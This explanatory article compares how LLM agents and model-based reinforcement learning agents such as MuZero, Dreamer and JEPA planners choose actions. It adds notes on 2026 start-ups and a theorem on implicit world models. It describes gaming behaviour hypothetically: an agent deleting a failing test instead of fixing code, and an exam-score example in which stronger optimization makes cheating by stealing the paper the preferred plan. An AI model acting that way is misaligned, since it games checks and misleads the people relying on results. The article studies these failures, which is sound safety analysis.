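# Language-Model Agents and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents: How They Differ in Safety

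## Reinforcement learning, language models and why the two are compared

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might edit files, book a flight or move a robot arm, and it chooses each action based on what happened after the last one. Most agents in use in 2026 run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network first trained to predict text written by people. By contrast, a model-based reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical reward, uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions, and picks the action whose predicted outcome scores best. The best-known example is MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that played chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned.

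Several well-funded companies intend to build general-purpose agents that predict and plan this way. Researchers disagree about whether such agents would be more dangerous than LLM agents or easier to control. Understanding the disagreement requires some terms from both fields.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen of a video game, say) and chooses an action (a push of the joystick). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The designers choose the reward function, which is the code or model that produces this number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.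 *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) compares the process to operant conditioning in psychology.

Training does not target the next reward alone. It targets the return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, a win on the third step from now has a discounted value of 0.81 if γ is 0.9.

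An agent can't observe the return in advance, so many agents also learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the return still to come from a situation s. A queen sacrifice in chess earns no immediate reward, but the position after it has a high value if it forces checkmate. In temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed, the agent adjusts V(s) after every step towards r + γV(s′), the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the new situation s′. It can therefore learn from the difference between successive estimates without waiting for the game to end. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of the safety debate depends on the distinction. Designers write the reward function, but the agent learns its value function from experience, so its estimates can be badly wrong in situations that training never covered.

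A model-free agent adjusts its policy, its value function or both from the rewards it has received, and has no separate component for predicting how its environment will change. DeepMind's early Atari-playing agents were model-free.

A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. The agent can use the world model when choosing an action, by having a planner compare the predicted outcomes of candidate actions, or during training, by training its policy on experience the world model generates. "Model-based" refers to this kind of model. A large language model is a model of text, and running an agent on one does not by itself make the agent model-based.

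### From text predictor to LLM agent

Developers first pretrain an LLM on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They adjust the network to raise the probability it assigns to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). This quantity depends only on how well the network predicts the text, not on any outcome in the world. The result is a base model, which can continue a physics lecture or a forum argument in the same style but does not reliably follow instructions.

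To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually train it on example dialogues and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard recipe the algorithm maximises something close to

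reward − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

where the KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Without it, training tends to find answers that score well and read badly. It also keeps the LLM fairly close to the human text it started from.

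Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The LLM attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks whether the final answer is correct or the unit tests pass, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Much of each attempt is chain of thought, the working that the LLM writes before its answer. The check typically scores only the result.

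AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover, shows how far reward can improve a system when there is a reliable way to check its work. David Silver and Richard Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. (Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern field.) Formal proof is an unusually favorable case because fatigue and flattery can't affect a proof checker, and few jobs have a comparable check.

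The last step is to wrap the trained LLM in a loop. A surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, and the LLM writes text. If the text contains a command, the program runs it and adds the output to what the LLM reads next. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Notes in files serve as memory. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation, the new text is the action and the LLM is the policy. LLMs first learned to use tools largely from human examples, according to Silver and Sutton, and have since learned more and more from execution feedback, where the agent runs code and observes what happens.

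A deployed language-model agent lacks some parts of the reinforcement learning setup. It receives no reward while it works, and its weights stay fixed, so it loses anything it learns unless it records it in its notes. It usually has no value function either. Silver and Sutton criticize RLHF for side-stepping the need for one by using human experts in place of machine estimates. This slightly overstates the history, because common RLHF algorithms do train a value network as an aid, but developers discard it when training ends.

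A current LLM agent is therefore accurately described as "partly reinforcement-trained". It began as a network trained to predict text, which could write code and explain a contract because it had learned a great deal about how people do both. RLHF and RLVR then changed what it does and how well it does it, so neither "text predictor" nor "reinforcement learning agent" is a complete description. Developers rarely publish how much of the training goes to each stage, so the proportions are hard to determine for any given product.

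The reinforcement learning that LLMs receive is also mostly model-free. RLHF and RLVR strengthen whatever scored well, without training a separate network to predict what an action will cause. Moving from today's LLM agents to model-based reinforcement learning agents would therefore change how much of the agent's behaviour comes from reward and how much from human text, and whether the agent chooses its actions by explicit prediction. Either change can happen without the other.

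### The forecast of an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton predict that both will change. They argue that reinforcement learning agents beat the best humans at Go, poker and StarCraft but succeeded only in closed problems with a precisely defined reward. LLMs moved beyond closed problems by learning from human text. In Silver and Sutton's view, this shift sacrificed the ability to discover new knowledge, which AlphaZero had shown when it found strategies for chess and Go that no human had taught it. They add that high-quality human data is running out, and that imitation alone probably cannot take a system beyond human ability in mathematics, coding or science.

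Silver and Sutton instead expect agents that learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years rather than within a single conversation, as an LLM does. These agents would interact with the world through sensors and software as well as dialogue, take their rewards from measured events in the world, and plan with world models. Silver and Sutton think today's technology is already a sufficient foundation for such agents, given the right algorithms.

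This is a forecast supported by argument, and the chapter reports no new experiment. Silver and Sutton have since founded companies that depend on the forecast being right. The chapter's claim that progress from human data alone was slowing also has limited bearing on LLM agents, because developers no longer train the leading ones on human data alone. Silver and Sutton partly acknowledge this, suggesting that the transition may already have begun inside LLMs, through systems that learn mathematics and coding from reward. If so, the era of experience could arrive gradually as LLM developers add more reinforcement learning, and there might be no clear point at which one design replaces the other.

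### What the companies plan, and what they have shown

Silver left DeepMind over the winter of 2025–26 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed round. Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI investment arm. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. They summarize the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." This would break almost completely with the way LLMs are trained. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, world models are at the core of Silver's vision, in which agents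 keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years.

In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had taken on six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft system. Press coverage up to December 2026 reports hires, money and a cloud contract, but no results or demonstrations, so the evidence for the plan is still Silver's earlier work. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) names AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself without human games, as the project's main reference. A system learning about medicine or engineering from scratch would lack the exact rules and undisputed winner that AlphaZero had in each game.

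Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, left Meta in late 2025 and set up Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers LLMs a dead end. In *Official launch* (2026), AMI Labs announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion and promised AI that understands how the world works, has long-term memory, can reason and plan, and is "controllable and safe". The company argues in *Real World. Real Intelligence* that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, so training a network to generate every detail of the future wastes effort on things like the movement of leaves. It therefore intends its world models to learn abstract representations that leave out the unpredictable details.

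AMI can cite more research than Ineffable, but it has no agent. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) covers preprints from LeCun's circle in late May, which offered theoretical support for his preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), but also found that current models remain brittle. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on 29 October claiming that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Even if that is true, an agent must also act in the world, not only represent it. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, told a conference in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch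 report. An encyclopedia article, *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, puts a saleable product about five years away.

Oak Lab is the youngest of the companies. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026). Their long-term aim is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The abstract of an earlier conference talk by Sutton, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes the design as "a model-based RL architecture" in which every component learns continually. The agent chooses a feature of its experience and sets itself the subtask of producing that feature. It then learns a skill for the subtask and a model of the skill's results, and plans with that model. Continual learning is central to the design because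 Sutton and Javed believe the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. They call this the "big world hypothesis" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Oak Lab has so far shown a learning rule, NetworkIDBD, developed by Sutton and Javed as an alternative to stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, attributes each error to all the weights, and in a noisy stream of experience it ends up fitting the noise. NetworkIDBD assigns credit selectively, to the signals that have proved predictive. The Next Web reports that in Sutton and Javed's own tests, it picked out the real pattern where the standard method did not. The rule would be useful in an agent that never stops learning, but building such an agent would take much more.

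The Next Web groups Silver, Sutton and LeCun together as people who think a machine should learn from experience, as a child does. All three have a low opinion of scaled-up text prediction, but they differ on the role of reward, which matters most for safety. Silver puts reinforcement learning first, and his agent becomes competent by learning from reward. LeCun wants very little reinforcement learning and has argued for years that learning from reward takes far too many trials. In his design, the world model learns mainly by observation, a planner then looks for actions that meet an objective the designers have set, and reinforcement learning is used only for minor corrections. Sutton wants to combine reward, a world model and a planner, with all of them learning continually. AMI's plan is thus model-based but barely uses reinforcement learning, so concerns about what reward does to an agent's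 goals apply to it much less than to Ineffable's. It is still fully subject to the concern about agents planning over internal representations that people cannot read.

Outsiders can already test at least one world model. On 11 November 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, with its weights and code under an open licence. Given an opening scene and a written description of an action, it generates a video of what it predicts will happen next, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). The institute intends agents to use it to try out actions in simulation before taking them. PAN 2 only makes predictions, so someone still has to supply the goal and the planner.

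LLM developers, meanwhile, are shipping products. *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November, lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI among the recent releases, and describes capabilities as advancing very fast. Many researchers at those two companies, and some at DeepMind, still expect LLMs to make much more progress, as The Decoder noted in *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Sutton himself said at a lecture in May that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will supersede LLMs, as The Tech (2026) reported. A wholesale shift to model-based agents is a real possibility with serious money behind it, but nobody has yet shown a general-purpose agent of that kind that competes with the LLM agents on sale.

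If the shift comes, some researchers expect it to make AI more dangerous, because it would remove the human-like dispositions that LLMs learn from human text and that make them manageable. Others, including LeCun, expect it to make AI less dangerous, because people could set, inspect and constrain the explicit objective that an agent plans towards.

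## How each kind of agent chooses an action

An LLM agent and a model-based agent can receive the same observation and choose the same action, but they compute it differently. Model-based agents also differ from one another in when they make their predictions, which matters for inspecting or interrupting the process.

### One decision by an LLM agent

Suppose a developer asks an LLM agent to find out why a test has started failing. The program that runs the LLM assembles the context, which is all the text the LLM will read before choosing its next action. The context contains standing instructions, a description of each tool and its inputs, the developer's request, and what the agent has already written and received. When the context becomes too long for the LLM to read, the program cuts or summarizes the older parts, and the agent continues without the details that were removed.

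From this text the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each result by the total gives the probability. When the temperature T is near 0, the program almost always draws the highest-scoring token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to draw one of the others. The program draws one token, adds it to the context and runs the network again for the next.

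Most current LLM agents write a chain of thought before acting. In this case, the agent might write that the test broke after a change to the date-handling code, and that reading the change would be quicker than rerunning everything. The network computes each token from all the earlier ones, so a chain of thought that ends with a plan to read the change makes a command to open the changed file much more probable.

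The LLM then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and inputs. The call has no effect outside the LLM until the surrounding program checks that the developer has permitted the command and runs it. The output becomes part of the context for the LLM's next decision, so if it shows that someone swapped the day and the month, the LLM is likely to write a command that swaps them back.

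The probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(action | context) = p(token₁ | context) × p(token₂ | context, token₁) × …

No separate component lists the alternatives, predicts what each would cause and compares the results. The LLM can write such a comparison in its chain of thought, and often does. But the comparison is itself sampled text, and nothing guarantees that the tool call will agree with it. (The network may also predict consequences internally without writing them down, which is a harder matter to establish.)

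A language-model agent chooses an action by sampling, not by maximizing anything. If training leaves it with a 1 percent probability of deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code, it will delete the test in about one run out of a hundred, even when every run starts from the same context.

### MuZero: searching with a learned model

MuZero does compare alternatives before it moves. Its predecessor AlphaZero also looked ahead, but its programmers had given it a perfect simulator of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a neural network that learns from play. The network has three parts:

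s⁰ = h(recent observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h encodes the situation (the last eight board positions in Go, or the last 32 screens and actions in Atari) as a latent state s⁰, which is a large array of numbers. The function g, the world model, takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The function f outputs a policy p, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a value v. MuZero can look several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without playing those moves in the real game.

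Trying every sequence of moves would take far too long, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising lines of play. The search consists of many short simulations. Each begins at the current position and follows moves that earlier simulations have tried, taking at every step the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken move a so far, and P(a) is the policy's probability for that move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this position, and n(a) is how many of them took move a. The factor c stays close to 1.25. The expression balances moves that have done well against moves that the search has hardly examined.

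For example, suppose a position has had 100 simulations, with values from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. One move has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.50. Another has a probability of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.55. The expression gives about 0.59 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so the next simulation explores the less-visited move. If its results are poor, its average drops and the search returns to the first move.

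When a simulation in MuZero's search reaches a move that no earlier simulation has tried, the dynamics function g predicts the reward and the new latent state, and the prediction function f estimates that state's value. The search then uses the result to update the average value of each move that led there. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then chooses a move at random, with probabilities based on how many simulations went through each one.

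All three parts of the network learn together from a single objective:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the current position and five steps beyond it. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. The target for each reward prediction is the reward that followed. The value target is the final result in board games, or in Atari the rewards of the next several steps plus an estimate of what comes after them. The policy's target is the move probabilities that the search produced. These are usually better than the policy's initial probabilities, so training the policy to match them gives the next search a better starting point.

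This objective does not require the latent state to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero's model need only predict reward, value and policy, so it can discard anything that has no bearing on them. For example, even a perfect model could ignore decorative clouds in a game's sky. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because it greatly reduces how much the model has to predict. However, it also means that people cannot rely on the model to predict side effects that the reward does not measure, and that they have no built-in way to read its latent states.

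MuZero's model does not explicitly contain the rules of the game. MuZero rules out illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the search, it could include an illegal move or continue past the end of the game, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real play.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,920 percent for the best earlier system, which was model-free. Lookahead helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero also played Atari well with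 a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without search. By the end of training, the policy had learned much of what the search had found.

### Dreamer: learning in imagined experience

Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind, takes this last effect much further by using its world model to train a policy and then acting on the policy alone. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, Dreamer 3, which has three networks: a world model, a critic (the value function) and an actor (the policy).

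Dreamer 3 starts by acting in its environment and storing what happens. The world model learns from these records to compress each observation into a latent state and to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. In plain notation its objective is

loss = prediction error + dynamics error + 0.1 · representation error

The prediction error covers the reward, the end of the episode and a reconstruction of the original observation, such as the pixels of a screen. The dynamics error measures how far the predicted latent state is from the one the encoder produces once the next observation arrives. The representation error pushes the encoder towards latent states that are easier to predict.

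The world model then generates experience for the other two networks. Starting from a stored situation, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. Hafner and his co-authors call these sequences imagined. The critic estimates the return beyond the sixteenth step, and training adjusts the actor to increase

(R − v) · log π(a | s) + η · entropy

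Here R is the return in the imagined sequence, which the algorithm rescales to suit games with very different scores, and v is the return the critic predicted. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. The entropy term, which has a very small weight η, rewards the actor for varying its actions so that it keeps exploring.

When Dreamer 3 acts, it encodes the latest observation and samples an action from the actor "without lookahead" (Hafner et al.). Parts of the world model still run, because the actor needs a latent state as input, but the agent does not imagine or compare any futures. In this respect Dreamer 3 resembles an LLM agent more than it resembles MuZero. There are no rejected plans to examine when it acts, because the comparisons took place during training, across millions of imagined steps, and their results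 remain only in the actor's weights.

Dreamer 3 matched or beat specialized algorithms across more than 150 tasks, using the same configuration for all of them. On Atari, it outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computation. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Collecting diamonds requires obtaining 12 items in order, and the agent is rewarded only when it obtains each item. Every Dreamer 3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. The task was somewhat easier than the ordinary game because the agents could craft an item with a single command and break blocks faster than a human player.

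Dreamer 3 also differs from MuZero in what its model learns. Stopping the reward and value predictions from shaping Dreamer 3's latent states hurt performance much less than removing the reconstruction of observations. Most of its useful knowledge therefore came from predicting observations.

Its successor relies on this kind of knowledge even more. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and never let it practise in Minecraft itself. Training had three phases. First, a world model learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The developers then added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that learned to recognize when a task was complete. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy inside imagined play, with the objective

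loss = ½ · mean log π(worse actions) − ½ · mean log π(better actions) + 0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_human)

"Better" and "worse" mean better or worse than the value function predicted, and the size of the difference has no effect. π_human is a frozen copy of the policy, taken after imitation. The KL term is the same kind of penalty that RLHF uses. It keeps the policy close to how people play.

The developers also withheld the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, though that part does receive the chosen actions. Otherwise, a model trained on successful recordings could learn that an agent told to mine diamonds tends to find them, whatever it does.

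In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds 0.7 percent of the time and an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine them, 29 percent of the time. The team also trained Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model to imitate the same recordings, and the resulting agent obtained the pickaxe in 11 percent of games. A 0.7 percent success rate is low for a task that experienced players finish in about 20 minutes, but the task requires about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had learned to do it from recordings alone.

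The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this recipe as broadly similar to how developers train LLMs. Both first train a large transformer to predict human-generated data, then apply reinforcement learning to sequences the system generates. The survey notes one difference, that an LLM uses the same network as both policy and world model. Dreamer 4 is therefore a model-based RL agent that, like an LLM, began by imitating people.

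### V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWAM: planning towards a picture

MuZero and Dreamer learn from reward, but the planners built on JEPA, the architecture LeCun favours, do not use it. Instead, a person shows the planner a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions that would produce a similar situation.

V-JEPA 2-AC, from LeCun's former group at Meta, controls a robot arm this way. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of a clip. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the developers then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm. The recordings had no rewards or task descriptions, and nothing marked which attempts had succeeded. For each frame the predictor receives the latent state, the position of the gripper and the action, which is a list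 of seven numbers describing how the gripper moves, turns and opens. Its objective is

loss = average |predicted next state − actual next state| + |predicted state two steps ahead − actual state|

All of these are latent states, so the predictor never has to produce an image. The second term trains it to make predictions from its own earlier predictions, which it must do whenever the agent plans more than one step ahead.

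*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes how planners of this type choose actions. The encoder turns the picture of the goal into a latent state. A search procedure called the cross-entropy method then draws many random action sequences, and the world model predicts the latent state that each would end in. The procedure keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first part of the best plan before it looks again and replans, so that it can correct for the model's errors.

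The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that V-JEPA 2-AC planned actions for physical Franka robot arms without training on the specific task. In controlled laboratories, it completed 65 to 80 percent of tasks that involved picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else.

The cross-entropy method is slow, because it starts with random actions and most random actions are useless. LeWAM, a small model of about 17 million parameters, begins with better guesses. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained the encoder, the world model and a policy together, with the objective

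loss = dynamics error + action error + λ · regularizer

The dynamics error is the difference between the predicted and actual latent states. The action error trains the policy to turn random noise, step by step, into actions like those in the recordings. The regularizer, whose weight is λ, prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state. The world model's predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless. The regularizer prevents this by pushing the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Removing it from LeWM, an earlier model without a policy, made the latent states lose all measurable information about the objects in a block-pushing task.

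To plan, LeWAM samples a set of action sequences from its policy and predicts where each would end. It then improves every sequence by gradient descent, adjusting the actions little by little to reduce

cost(plan) = mean squared difference between the predicted final state and the goal state

A small extra penalty keeps the adjusted plans close to the ones the policy proposed. LeWAM picks the plan with the lowest cost, executes its first five actions and replans.

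Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for LeWM with the cross-entropy method. It also produced plans about 32 times faster on the four tasks where Fu and colleagues compared speeds. When the goal was 100 steps away on those four tasks, LeWAM's success rate fell to 46.2 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for LeWM. These planning results all come from simulation, and on physical robots the team tested only the policy, without planning. The policy succeeded in 33.3 percent of trials, compared with 38.9 percent for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method.

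Strictly speaking, neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor LeWAM is a model-based RL agent, because they were not trained on reward. The user gives them a goal for each task, whereas MuZero learns a single goal, captured in its value function, over the course of training. The user's goal must be something that someone can show in a picture, which is easy for a stacked block but hard for a fair contract.

A search can still go wrong when an agent plans without reward. Hegde and colleagues at Nvidia, whose model is also named LeWAM, found that searching over raw actions failed when the world model had learned from only about 200 human demonstrations. They attribute this to the search finding actions for which the model wrongly predicts success. They got better results by searching over the random noise from which their policy generates its actions, so that each candidate was something the policy might have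 done anyway. Dreamer 4's KL term and Fu and colleagues' extra penalty serve a similar purpose. All three methods let a system optimize while keeping it close to behaviour it has learned from recordings.

### One choice at different strengths of optimization

The KL penalty in RLHF does this for LLMs, and its strength can decide which plan an agent chooses. An invented example makes the effect easy to calculate. An agent has the task of raising a student's exam score, and there are two plans:

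- Plan A is to tutor the student, which leads to a score of 70.
- Plan B is to obtain the exam paper beforehand. It leads to a score of 95 with probability 0.8, and to 0 otherwise because the school finds out. The average is 0.8 × 95 = 76.

A planner that maximizes the expected score picks B, because 76 is more than 70. The calculation includes the risk of getting caught but gives no weight to honesty, because the objective doesn't include it.

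Now suppose that a base model, asked to continue a description of the task, proposes A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent of the time. Most of the text it learned from describes people who prepare for exams by studying. Developers then train it on the exam score with a KL penalty of strength β. The training objective is

expected score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model's distribution over plans and π is the trained model's. The best possible π has a simple form:

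π(plan) ∝ π₀(plan) · exp(expected reward / β)

We can derive the formula by writing the objective as the sum over plans of π · [reward − β · log(π/π₀)] and maximizing it subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one plan to another can't improve the objective, so reward − β · log(π/π₀) must be the same for every plan. Solving for π gives the formula. The base model's probability is a starting weight, which the reward multiplies by a factor that grows as β shrinks.

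In the example the rewards differ by 6 points, so the odds of B against A are (0.01 / 0.99) · exp(6/β). They come out as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Probability of plan B |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 1.3 | about 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% |

As β approaches 0, the probability of B approaches 100 percent. The change is abrupt because of the penalty for departing from the base model. A policy that always chose B would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, from the base model. At β = 10, the penalty would be 46 points, for a gain of only 6. At β = 1, the penalty would be 4.6 points, which makes a large shift towards B worthwhile. The effect of β depends on the scoring scale. If exam scores ran from 0 to 1, a β of 0.01 would have the same effect as a β of 1 here.

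In this example, the base model and the planner are at opposite ends of a scale of optimization strength. An LLM under a weak penalty nearly always makes the planner's choice, and a planner with a strong enough penalty for unusual plans would nearly always choose tutoring. Predicting whether an agent will cheat requires knowing how strongly its training or search optimized the score and what the score measures, as well as whether it is an LLM or a planner. A human rater who read plan B would probably mark it down, but an automatic check that recorded only the exam result would not.

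The formula describes the best possible policy under the objective, but developers stop training long before the model reaches it. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what the model tries. If the model attempts each task eight times, a plan with a probability of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of appearing at least once. A model might therefore train on the score for a long time without ever receiving a reward for B. Once B appears and is rewarded, though, it becomes more likely in later attempts.

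Developers who use RLVR often drop the KL penalty, partly because a unit test is harder to exploit than a model of human ratings. This sets β to 0, so the objective no longer penalizes departures from the base model's behavior. In theory, this would make the trained LLM a pure maximizer, but the base model's habits still influence it because training starts from that model and runs for a limited number of steps.

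The formula's largest omission is the difficulty of finding plans that the base model would almost never propose. Suppose another plan, C, is a scheme no person has written about, with an expected score of 90 and a base-model probability of one in a trillion. At β = 0.5, the formula gives C a probability of over 99 percent. No training run would reach that probability, because the model would need about a trillion attempts to produce C once. A planner with an accurate world model might find C in a single search, because it can score action sequences that nobody has tried. AlphaZero found its unfamiliar strategies in chess and Go through this kind of search and self-play.

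Planners differ in how widely they search. MuZero gives few simulations to moves with low probability under its policy, and both models named LeWAM start from actions their policies have learned from recordings. The cross-entropy method usually starts from a broad random distribution, so it depends less on what people have done before, but it needs far more computation to find actions that work.

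## Implicit world models and mixed systems

MuZero has a separate network that predicts the results of moves, and an LLM agent on its own has none. But a network can learn an ability without having a component designed for it. To choose good actions, an agent may have to learn how its environment works, and it may even learn to plan. Developers also build mixed systems in which an LLM agent consults a separate world model, as well as world models with no agent attached.

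### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on their error.

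The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence, so "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2.

A general agent, as Richens and colleagues define it, receives a goal as an input and does reasonably well at every goal up to some depth n:

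P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

This is a bound on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. An agent can therefore fail often at a hard goal and still have low regret.

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can pull an unreliable lever that sometimes opens a door, which then closes again. An investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

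- Press the red button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most r times.
- Press the blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than r times.

The robot's first action shows which alternative it considers more likely to succeed. Blue is the better choice when r is 0, and red is certain to succeed when r is 100. If the lever works 30 percent of the time, an optimal agent switches from blue to red when r reaches 30, the median number of openings. The investigator can therefore estimate this probability from the switching point and build the whole model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

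An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, so its switching point is less exact. Richens and colleagues show that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. The depth of the goals matters more than the agent's reliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so at a depth of 1,001, the error is still at most 0.065.

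The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an ideal agent of this type. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Even a far-sighted agent that is competent at ordinary goals may not have learned about rare disasters. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, the upper bound on the error at a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability.

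Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method can work on agents that aren't competent at every goal, although real workplaces have far more than 20 states.

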